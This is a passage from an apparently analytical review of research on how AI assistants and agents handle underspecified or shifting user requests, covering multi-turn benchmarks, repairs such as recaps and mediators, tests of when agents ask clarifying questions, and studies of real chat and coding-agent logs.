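Only the reveals test how an assistant handles an incomplete request. Acting on 1400 before the user corrects it isn't premature, and neither is searching New York before the user mentions Brooklyn. On maths, most of the performance loss came from switches, which test whether the assistant keeps up with the user.

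Two further checks support this reading. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of a maths conversation what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals, but only 82% of the time in those with two switches. They also lengthened some conversations from four turns to seven by repeating earlier messages. Accuracy barely changed, from 87.0% to 87.5%, so extra turns alone did not lower it.

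Tack and colleagues add details on only two later turns, while Laban and colleagues split each instruction as finely as they could. So the 96.0% is not enough to conclude that newer models have overcome the problem seen in 2025.

The results on search tasks are much more worrying. GPT 5.5 dropped from 65% to 46% on 100 questions when the user only revealed details gradually. A late clue in a maths problem changes a short calculation, but an agent with one vague clue can run up to 50 searches per turn, mostly on the wrong candidates, and the results stay in its context. Tack and colleagues suggest that this accumulated material distracts the agent. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT 5.1 lost only 4 points under the same conditions, and GPT 5.5 scored higher, at 57%, when the user also revised details and switched tasks. The 46% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies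 on it.

The largest drops in score are the least informative about how well the models understood the user. On the software tasks, GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, Grok 4.20 from 84% to zero and Mistral Large 3 from 56% to zero. Tack and colleagues attribute these drops to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, and give GPT 5.1 as an example. It used fewer than 4 in 100 calls to run or edit code, and the rest to look around. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which also tended to hit the limit, were given 200 calls per turn, and DeepSeek's score didn't fall at all.

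### What the repairs reveal

If assistants fail because they lose track of what the user has said, a reminder should fix the problem. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder. In "snowball", the user repeats all the earlier pieces of the request each time they add a new one. In "recap", the conversation runs as usual, and then the user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists every piece and asks for one more try.

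GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four tasks when the request came in pieces, 65.3 with snowball and 76.6 with recap. It scored 90.9 when its first message contained the same list of pieces. Recap gives the assistant that list after its earlier attempts, so if the earlier turns were harmless, it should score at least as well. Its score was 14 points lower, which means that something in the earlier conversation lowered it. The cause could be the assistant's own wrong answers, which would fit the premature-commitment account, or the general clutter of a long exchange.

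When Laban and colleagues warned assistants at the start that the request would probably be incomplete and spread over several turns, scores rose by about 1%, even less than with a reminder.

Tack and colleagues tried a stronger reminder, the "oracle recap". After each message, it states the user's current goal and every detail that still applies, with any corrections already made, so the assistant no longer has to work out what the user wants. On database tasks with switches, the recap raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it got the complete question in a single turn. Most of the loss therefore came from tracking the request. The remaining 5-point gap suggests that old material interferes even when the request is clear, although that is only five questions out of 100.

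Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different diagnosis. They regard early guessing as a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful, and argue that making models bigger cannot solve the problem. Their argument splits the chance of giving a response R, after a conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

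Here I stands for each thing the user might want. P(R | I) reflects how well the model does a task when the task is clear, and P(I | C) reflects how well it infers the task from the conversation, C. If the user has left something out, C doesn't contain it. A larger model may get better at guessing what a typical user would mean, but it still can't determine what this user means.

This is right about the opening turns. If Jay's friend has asked only how long he needs, a model of any size lacks the information about the melting. But by the last turn of a sharded conversation all the information is there, and models still fail on problems they can solve from a list of the same pieces, so missing information doesn't explain those failures. A model also doesn't have to guess before then, since it can reply with a question or wait, and nothing in the formula prevents a better model from learning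 to do so.

The supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. In the 2025 results, models kept roughly 60% of their performance, with a range of about 50% to 66%. Liu and colleagues' reanalysis misreports this as a constant loss of about 60%, whatever the size of the model. Size seems to help up to a point. Tack and colleagues found that the smallest of three GPT 5.4 models lost considerably more than the other two when the user's request evolved, even though all three were nearly equal on complete questions.

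Liu and colleagues propose a fix that is useful whether or not the theory is right. A second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant works from that. The mediator follows a short set of rules, which another model writes after comparing failed conversations with the complete requests behind them. One rule might be that a user who hasn't approved an answer is probably not satisfied with it. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score on four tasks rose from 48.5 to 72.6.

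| Repair | Model and tasks | Complete request | In pieces or changing | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | GPT-4o, four tasks | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Recap | GPT-4o, four tasks | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| Oracle recap | GPT 5.5, database tasks with switches | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2, four tasks | 91 | 48.5 | 72.6 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete requests, but their four task scores average 91.)

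Simpler ways of carrying information forward helped much less than the mediator. On GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score from 53.6 to 54.7 and a memory system raised it to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9. The assistant seems to do better when it receives a clean request instead of a collection of facts. The rules come from the same kind of artificial conversation as the test, so they might help less with real users, who leave things out in their own ways.

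Liu and colleagues deliberately use the mediator to change only the assistant's input, not how readily it answers. An assistant could therefore gain 24 points and still produce an answer at every turn.

### Ideas the user drops

People may also float an idea and then withdraw it, as the newsletter editor might with the monthly schedule. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Intent-Eval, which uses 414 of the tasks from the 2025 study. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the assistant has to work out the cost. Partway through, the user suggests making it two bags. The answer is still $300 if the user then drops the suggestion, but $150 if they go ahead with it.

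Only the final response counts, so a lucky early guess earns nothing. The averages for eight models, including several from 2026, were:

| How the request arrives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.73% |
| In pieces | 55.43% |
| In pieces, with two extra questions from the user that change nothing | 51.00% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user accepts | 49.88% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejects | 47.37% |

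The large drop between the top two rows shows that models released after 2025 still have the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, fell from 95% to 77% on maths.

A rejected suggestion lowered scores by a further 8.06 points, more than an accepted one did, even though it left the task unchanged. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers that went wrong only when the user had rejected a change, and found the rejected content in 59.63% of them. Their check counts any mention, including one in an explanation, so a match doesn't always mean that the model used the rejected value. Sometimes it clearly did, as in a problem where a user considered raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 a task and decided against it, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 in its calculation.

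An assistant can fail to discard a rejected suggestion even if it hasn't answered early. Putting the suggestion, its rejection and the whole task in a single message still lowered accuracy by 7.52 points, though the assistant had no earlier turn in which to commit to an answer.

Performance also depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 85% or above on code in every multi-turn condition. On database tasks, every model but one scored above 85% when the request came in a single message, but five of the eight solved only 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks when it came in pieces. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly by chance, so something about those tasks or how they are marked may be limiting the scores.

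### When the assistant looks things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, so a request that arrives in pieces can also go wrong during the search. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the 2025 experiment with such systems. They split up 750 questions that need facts from several documents, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a version with no search. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlapped with the correct answer.

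Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. With the full history, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points. This is the same pattern as in 2025, but much milder.

Handa and Azad then divided the loss in two. The difference between full and concatenated requests measures the effect of rewording, and the difference between concatenated and sharded requests measures the effect of spreading the pieces over several turns. BM25, a keyword search method, lost 11.7 points to rewording but regained 5.2 when the pieces arrived separately, because it had more chances to find the right documents. HippoRAG lost only 1.4 points to rewording and another 3.4 to the extra turns. The total losses were similar, 6.5 points for BM25 and 4.8 for HippoRAG, so the totals alone don't show that BM25's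 loss had nothing to do with answering too soon.

Even when the search found every supporting passage for both the sharded and full versions, the sharded conversations scored 11.6 points lower than the full questions. Recap and snowball closed the gap completely for some search methods, all of which use a language model to pick out names or keywords before searching. Neither closed it completely in the 2025 study.

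Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, so a large fall is not inevitable. But its unreliability nearly doubled, so a user could still have a bad conversation. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a smaller model from the same family, fell from 97% to 70% on maths in Intent-Eval. Although the two results come from different tasks, they are a reason not to assume that a model family resists the problem consistently.

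### What a fall in accuracy says about premature commitment

Premature commitment means answering too early, so accuracy alone doesn't measure it. An assistant can answer before it has the whole request and still be right, or wait for the whole request and still be wrong.

Under the 2025 scoring, an assistant that answers Jay's question at every turn gets full marks if it finally says five hours, even though the user has had to read four wrong answers first. An assistant that waits until it has all five pieces and then makes an arithmetic mistake gets no marks, even though it was right to wait.

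The tests also leave out most of what makes acting early harmful. The simulated user never acts on a wrong answer, never gives up and always has another piece of the request to offer, so a wrong early guess has an L of zero in the rule for asking. An assistant that scores well under these conditions might still do a lot of damage if it could email the subscribers.

A fall in accuracy may therefore have several causes. Early commitment is a plausible one, given the shortfall after a recap and the bloated programs. But assistants also lost points because they mixed up an old task with a new one, used a value that the user had withdrawn, searched with the wrong words or ran out of tool calls. None of these studies shows how much of the fall is due to each cause.

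The best direct evidence of premature commitment in the 2025 study is a detail about the replies. On the database and tool-calling tasks, Laban and colleagues found that models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, when they had only the general aim. That is acting before the user has said what they want, whatever the final score. (The same was true of captions and summaries, but those tasks required an attempt at every turn.)

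Anyone using this method to judge an assistant should therefore keep the record of reply types and count how often the assistant gives a finished answer while a necessary piece of the request is still missing. In Jay's case, "three hours" would count as a fault even if "five hours" came next.

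## Measuring whether agents ask before they act

In a sharded conversation, the simulated user eventually supplies all the missing information, even if the assistant never asks. An agent usually gets one instruction and then works alone, so anything the user left out stays missing unless the agent asks. In tests of whether agents ask, the agent gets its tools, a task with information missing, and a way to question a simulated user who has that information.

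### Removing something that matters

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind from three existing task collections. MCP-Atlas covers choosing and using software tools, TheAgentCompany covers office work in a simulated software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro covers repairing real code. The test includes only tasks that agents could finish, or at least get well into, when given complete instructions.

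A language model then reads each instruction and picks out pieces that could go. These may concern the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a spending limit), an input (which file to use) or the context (who "the team" is). The model gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the task, and guessability is how easily an agent could work out the right value. Together they give

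priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of an output file, which the agent has to be told, scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The model then deletes one or two pieces and repairs the grammar. In one payroll task, the agent had to take an attendance file and a list of salary rates, calculate each employee's total earnings and put them in a spreadsheet. The shortened version omits the calculation but still requires a column called "Total Earnings". An agent could probably infer the missing step from that heading, so the model's scores aren't enough to show that a piece matters.

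Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each shortened task several times and sorted the tasks by the results:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeded, so the agent could do without the missing piece.
- **New task:** every attempt gave the same answer, which was right for the shortened instruction and wrong for the original. For example, "Find me all users" is a perfectly good request, even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

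Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new. Pu and colleagues discarded the new tasks and chose 285 tasks from the other groups across the three collections.

### How much questions recover

Each agent had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. The table gives averages across the models tested.

| Collection | Complete instruction | Something missing | Something missing, agent can ask | Share of the loss recovered |
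|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

Asking questions helped most when the missing information was essential. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask. These figures overstate how well the agents would do in everyday use, because they count the best of three attempts and a user normally gets only one.

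Some of the smaller gains may not come from asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when it was allowed to ask. Either the prompt change that came with this option made it more careful or the difference was chance. GPT-5.2 gained only slightly more on the same measure, 8.1 points, so its gain may not come from asking either.

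GPT-5.2's rise from 69% to 91% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks passed is probably inflated. Without asking, it passed none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks and all 69 of the others, which is what the definitions would produce if its own attempts had been used to sort the tasks. In that case, some of the 31 may be tasks that it failed through bad luck and would have passed on another try without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the 31 without asking, so not every model needed the missing information.

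### Asking too much and too little

The agents' prompt included warnings that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. Even so, the agents differed greatly in how often they asked questions.

To check whether the questions were good, Pu and colleagues had another language model judge the attempts in which an agent asked at least one. Over-asking included repeating a question, asking about something the task already stated, and asking several questions for little benefit. Under-asking included starting critical work before asking and relying on an unchecked assumption.

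| Model | Attempts with a question: MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro | Over-asked | Under-asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

The last two columns exclude every attempt in which the model asked no question, so they miss the clearest cases of under-asking. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's 31% excludes the half of its MCP-Atlas attempts in which it went ahead without asking. These models were current in February 2026 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are more useful for illustrating the two errors than for choosing a model.

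In failed attempts, under-asking rose from an average of 26% to 48%, and over-asking rose from 19% to 27%. Because both rose, these figures don't show that more questions would have prevented the failures. Difficult tasks may produce both bad questions and failures. The judge's definition of over-asking also depends partly on whether the questions helped, so a failed attempt is more likely to qualify.

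The judge faulted the quality of the questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts, mostly because the model put several questions into one message. That seems harsh, since a user with other work to do might prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

### Forcing an agent to ask more

If agents stop asking questions too early, making them ask more should improve their answers. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Correctness* with Claude Opus 4.8, which had to turn requests for information from a database into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A request to "rank the products", for example, may not say what to rank them by.

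The main test used 171 requests with an average of 3.56 known gaps each. Li and colleagues had already checked that the agent could write the correct query when given all the missing answers, so failures were unlikely to be caused by difficult SQL.

When the agent chose how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3 per request and got 74.3% right. When Li and colleagues set the number, it got 64.9% right with two questions and 88.9% with ten. The agent, a model released in May 2026, had therefore been committing prematurely, submitting queries while the user still had useful information to give.

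But many of the extra questions were poor. When told to ask ten, the agent asked 9.5 on average. Of these, 4.8 were about a known gap, 2.9 were about details that weren't critical, and 1.8 were questions the simulated user couldn't answer. Since there were only 3.56 gaps per request, the agent must have asked about some gaps more than once.

Li and colleagues also told the agent to list its questions in advance and then ask them. On average, it planned 4.1 questions and asked 3.3. They interpret the transcripts as showing that the agent became confident after a few answers and forgot the remaining questions. A further experiment suggests that earlier answers rarely made later questions unnecessary. It used a method called PlanPool, which keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation and prevents the agent from submitting its query until it has asked or deliberately deleted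 each one. The agent deleted a question in only 4.7% of cases. Accuracy reached 81.3% with an average of 4.2 questions, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary plan.

Accuracy also includes many lucky guesses. When the agent chose how many questions to ask, it got 40.4% of requests right despite not asking about at least one known gap, and 33.9% right after asking about all of them. Li and colleagues count only the second group as "grounded" successes. They call a wrong answer a "silent failure" if the agent didn't ask about every gap.

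It would be a mistake to aim only at reducing silent failures. On a second set of 225 requests, PlanPool cut them from 19.1% to 8.4%, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. The share of requests that the agent got wrong after asking about everything must therefore have risen, from 13.8% to 24.5%. The user answered 3.6 questions per request instead of 2.0 and received no more correct results. (A grounded answer may still be worth something to a user who needs to know what it rests on.)

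### Stopping too soon or asking badly

An agent that asks questions and still fails may have asked too few or asked the wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses logic puzzles to distinguish these two causes. For example, a model might be told that Alice is smart if she is plain and proud, and have to work out whether she is smart. It can ask for one fact per turn, for up to ten turns, and can answer at any point.

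Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether the facts the model has collected settle the answer. This measure, called final sufficiency, does not depend on the model's answer. When three facts were missing, Gemini 3 Flash collected enough information in only 40.5% of puzzles but answered 67.5% of all puzzles correctly. The answer is always true or false, so guessing at random in the remaining puzzles would have brought its accuracy to about 70%.

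The researchers then rejected any answer that a model gave before asking three questions, and told it to ask another question. The model could choose what to ask, and after three questions it could stop asking even if they had been useless. Each model played 400 puzzles with three missing facts.

| Model | Final sufficiency: usual rules | Early answers rejected | Average turns: usual rules | Early answers rejected |
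|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8% | 82.5% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The larger Qwen model had clearly been stopping too soon, since its final sufficiency nearly doubled. It also asked poor questions, because it still lacked the necessary facts in almost half the puzzles after nearly five questions, when three good ones would have been enough. The changes for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-mini were small enough to be chance. These two models already asked about six questions per puzzle, so the three-question minimum seldom affected them.

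Rejecting an answer also tells the model that it needs more information, which it wouldn't otherwise know. Both Qwen models then asked more than the rule required, perhaps because the rejection had made them more cautious. The gains therefore show what the models can do when corrected, but an ordinary user who doesn't know what is missing can't correct them this way.

Models seem to detect that information is missing but underestimate how much. In a separate test, they had to give the number of facts a puzzle lacked. They almost never answered zero, but when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Giving them the correct number helped them only a little in choosing the right facts.

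The models that collected enough facts also tended to keep asking questions afterward. When three facts were missing, GPT-5 had enough facts by the end in 95.5% of puzzles and asked at least one unnecessary question in 81.5%. Extra questions were reasonable in this test because it didn't penalize them, but they would be irritating in a conversation.

### What developers report

Developers can also count how often agents ask questions in real use, as Anthropic has done for its coding agent, Claude Code. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* summarises the results. Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and only 13% to clarify a vague request.

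jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that Claude Code asked for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic's internal figures show that Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures predate Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

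The agent asks more when there is more to ask about, which is encouraging, but the counts don't show how often it should have asked and didn't. In 32% of the interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context, and the agent could presumably have asked for some of it.

Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5 addresses the opposite problem, too much planning when a task is ambiguous. It suggests adding the instruction "When you have enough information to act, act". This is reasonable advice if the model can correctly judge when it has enough, which the database agent and the Qwen models failed to do. The guide doesn't measure how common overplanning is.

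Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include two related results that don't measure whether a model asks when a request is incomplete. In June 2026, Anthropic reported under "agentic safety" that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, resists malicious attacks about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but an agent could resist every attack and still guess what its user wanted instead of asking. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about potentially harmful requests earlier than its predecessor did, for instance by asking what an artifact is for before making it. Such questions are meant to prevent misuse, so an increase in them wouldn't show that the model is better at noticing missing information, such as a refund policy.

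### Designing a test

Anyone building their own test first has to decide what to remove from each request. Deleting words is simple but can make it obvious that something is missing. One office task asked for sky-blue header cells and horizontally centred values. After the deletions, the second instruction read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no user would write.

Vague wording is more realistic than a deleted detail and harder for agents to handle. Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the office tasks when a detail was deleted, but only 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that such phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

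The test should include tasks with nothing important missing, or an agent that always asks will look ideal. On the benign office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 58% of attempts with its usual prompt and 88% when told to plan first. It also helps to run the test with and without a warning that information may be missing. When a similar reminder was removed from the logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final sufficiency fell by 14 points, although GPT-5-mini's barely changed. All these simulated users already know what they want, so a tester needs a different method for people who are still deciding.

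The next decision is how much to penalize an agent for asking a question. Pu and colleagues varied how Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt described the user. When the prompt described a user sitting beside the agent, waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions therefore added less than half as many points per question as the first 124. The agent sensibly asked the executive fewer questions, but its score included no penalty for the interruptions.

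Pu and colleagues also divide the gain by the number of questions, which favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the office tasks by this measure with a gain of 4.8 points, while GPT-5.2 ranked near the bottom despite gaining 6.5. It seems better to subtract points for each question and each wrong result, as in the rule for when to ask. The table does this for Li and colleagues' main test, with a right answer worth 10.

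| How the agent asks | Correct | Questions | Wrong answer costs 5, question costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 5, question costs 0.1 | Wrong answer costs 100, question costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself | 74.3% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | −20.6 |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 | −14.8 |
| Told to ask ten | 88.9% | 9.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 | −11.7 |

The same agent works best with its default behavior if questions are a fairly large burden on the user, but works best when made to ask ten questions if that burden is small or mistakes are serious. A tester who reports only accuracy ignores the burden and will always prefer the agent that asks ten questions.

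Even with a flat penalty per question, testers still have to decide which questions were useless. The simulated user can answer only from what whoever wrote the task included, so a real person might have had a good answer to an "unanswerable" question. Questions that the agent could have settled by looking in a folder are easier to identify as useless. For the others, a tester could replay the conversation several times with different plausible answers. If the agent produces the same spreadsheet whether the user says "bold headings" or "plain headings", it either didn't need to ask or ignored the reply, and the tester should be able to tell which from the transcript.

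## Measuring it with people who are still deciding

Jay's snowball problem, the payroll spreadsheet and the database queries each had a right answer that could be hidden from the assistant. The editor wondering about a monthly newsletter doesn't have a right answer yet, so tests like these cover underspecified requests but not requests from people who are still deciding what they want.

Newer benchmarks meant to resemble everyday work have the same limit. *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on long projects, recognizes that users rarely start with a complete specification, but the assistant can recover the hidden requirements from earlier sessions, from files or by asking. In *IntentRL* (2026), the simulated user receives a ready-made "Intent List", finds the item that the assistant's question is about, and answers from it. A user who follows those instructions never has to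 say "I haven't decided". *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that such users can't reject the goal itself, because the designer fixes their willingness in advance.

Kim and colleagues came closer with a simulated user who discovers requirements along the way. But they point out that some real users start with no direction and form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Their simulator does not model that influence.

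In one transcript from *Beyond expert users* (2026), a user said after one round of questions that they were "open" or "flexible" on most of the remaining points. GPT-5.2 stopped asking, summed up a target with several points unsettled, and proposed to start its research. That was right if "I'm open" meant that anything would do, but it can also mean that the user hasn't thought about it yet. In another transcript, 14 of 20 questions went back over requirements the user had already stated, so an assistant can easily ask too many questions about settled points while missing unsettled ones.

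### A quarter of a million conversations

Real conversations must include plenty of undecided people. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, sampled at random between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers, who are at Stanford, wrote questions about each conversation, such as how precise the user's wording was. Anthropic then ran Clio, a tool in which a model answers the questions and groups similar conversations. The researchers received only the totals and group descriptions and never saw the conversations.

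Most requests were loosely worded. On a scale from 1 (a vague, high-level goal) to 6 (precise, with explicit criteria for success), the average was 2.74 and the most common score was 2. (The paper's main text gives the scale as 1 to 5, but the model's instructions go up to 6.) In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole output at once. People were more careful when more was at stake. The precision score was 21% higher for the most serious tasks than for the most trivial, and the average conversation lasted 12.4 turns instead of 6.5.

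However, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that something is missing. "Tell me a joke" is very vague, but the user has nothing to add.

The findings on friction are more relevant. Shao and colleagues count as friction anything that slows the user's progress, and the model found some in 49.7% of conversations. It also gave a cause:

| Cause of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
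|---|---|---|
| A vague request, made worse by the model's misreading | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited abilities | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| The user alone, nearly always through a vague request | 19.4% | 9.6% |

The top row is what we would expect if assistants often guessed at missing details and guessed wrong. About one conversation in five is a lot, but it isn't a count of premature commitment. The assistant could have misread the user late in a conversation, after the user had settled everything. Friction also includes "clarification loops", so an assistant that asked a sensible question might have added to the total. And the instructions gave "underspecified prompt" and "misinterprets intent" as examples of causes, which may have made the model more likely to choose them.

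Not all the friction was harmful. Shao and colleagues illustrate their labels with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In one labeled "productive", the assistant misread an ambiguous abbreviation, the user explained it, and the assistant rewrote its answer. By the standard for acting on an underspecified request, the wrong guess was easy to correct and perhaps reasonable.

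In about half of the conversations with friction, the user repaired the problem directly, for example by supplying missing material or correcting the output, and 62% of those repairs ended productively. So users do a lot of work that an earlier question might have saved them. The study can't show how many users gave up, because someone who leaves for good sends no further message to label.

Undecided users are almost impossible to identify in these figures. The instructions for rating a task's importance put "open-ended exploration" under the same label as casual chat and simple questions, and "exploring ideas" with low-stakes tasks. The researchers coded users as passive when they responded to friction with terse commands, vague complaints or "no preference". Some of these users probably couldn't be bothered to explain, but others may not have known what they wanted.

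The researchers checked the labels only lightly. For each question, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million conversations, which the researchers could not inspect. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which can do much more before the user has a chance to object.

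### Real coding sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that logs sessions to their public code repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%, so they objected about half the time. (The 3% is much lower than the figure Anthropic had published for the same agent, and Baumann and colleagues don't explain why.)

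The amount of pushback doesn't by itself show that the agent should have asked far more often. Some of the pushback consists of reports that the code doesn't work, and asking the user a question won't prevent a bug. The definition also covers changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted at the time. The model that labelled the pushback was right on only 79 of 100 test prompts, even when it just had to separate pushback from everything else.

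In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to leave its planning mode, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its tool calls overall. People often stop the agent when it has a plan and is about to start changing files. This shows that users make use of a pause when they get one, but it doesn't prove that the plans were premature, because a finished plan is an obvious place to object.

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. "Expert nitpickers" have a stable goal and correct the details, "vague requesters" leave many decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" redirect the goal partway through. Mind changers account for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and 8.0% of the others. These categories are useful, but none of them identifies users who are still deciding. The labelling instructions also count anyone who mostly gives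 short commands or picks from options as a vague requester, so that category can include developers who know exactly what they want.

Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 56% when they shared the work. The higher rate could mean that the code suited their needs better or, as the researchers warn, that they checked it less closely. A worse problem for measuring unwanted work is that the dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's output entirely.

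### What people write when they expect an AI to charge ahead

Logs contain only what people chose to type, and that may depend on how they expect an assistant to behave. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at their own institution to describe a months-long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Each version took 20 minutes, and the order varied. The projects included a gesture-driven musical instrument, a literature review and a home renovation.

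The versions written for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for colleagues averaged 175. Participants gave colleagues a direction, a reason to care and some open questions (the "compass"). They gave the AI templates, lists of sources, step-by-step procedures and required stops (the "railway tracks"). One participant told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before looking for papers. Another expected the AI to "steamroll right ahead" without such a stop. A third worried that an AI told to "use a database" would set up something powerful and hard to maintain, while a colleague would realize that the project needed something simple.

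The extra detail didn't mean they had decided more. They were writing about the same project both times, and one of them said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start. The participant who added the approval steps felt that her list of instructions had "some sort of like, finality to it". These specifications resemble the compromised questions that people took to Taylor's librarians. A long, firm specification may come from someone who is still undecided and is afraid of what the AI will do with a short one. An annotator who sees only the specification would probably mark it as finished.

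The participants wanted a collaborator that questions the plan before it starts. Petridis and colleagues suggest rough drafts, small trial runs of the whole project, and agreed points for checking in, but they didn't test any of these. No AI carried out the specifications either, so the study is about what participants expected from the models they had in mind, which were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. With only sixteen experienced users from one company, the study can show that people write this way, but not how common it is.

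### Whether the user's effort pays off

The rule for asking or acting treats the user's time as a cost. For someone who is still deciding, time spent with the assistant can also be what produces the decision. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, propose to measure this with "collaborative effort scaling", which tracks how much better the result gets as the user puts in more effort. (The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.)

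Let U_k be the quality of the result after round k of a conversation. Shen and colleagues calculate three numbers for each task and average them over all tasks:

- overall utility: the highest U_k in any round
- refinement gain: the highest U_k minus the quality of the first draft
- usability drop: the quality at the point where an impatient user would quit, minus the quality at the end

The impatient user quits after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

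The test task was travel planning. A request might be for a five-day trip from Omaha to Michigan, and GPT-4o played a traveller with further preferences that the agent could ask about. The conversation could last up to 30 rounds. Each plan was scored from 0 to 1 on whether it made sense and met the traveller's constraints. The test used a basic agent and one with an extra planning step in which it decided whether to consult the traveller.

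| Model | Working alone | Basic agent: first draft | Basic agent: last plan | Planning agent: first draft | Planning agent: last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.665 |
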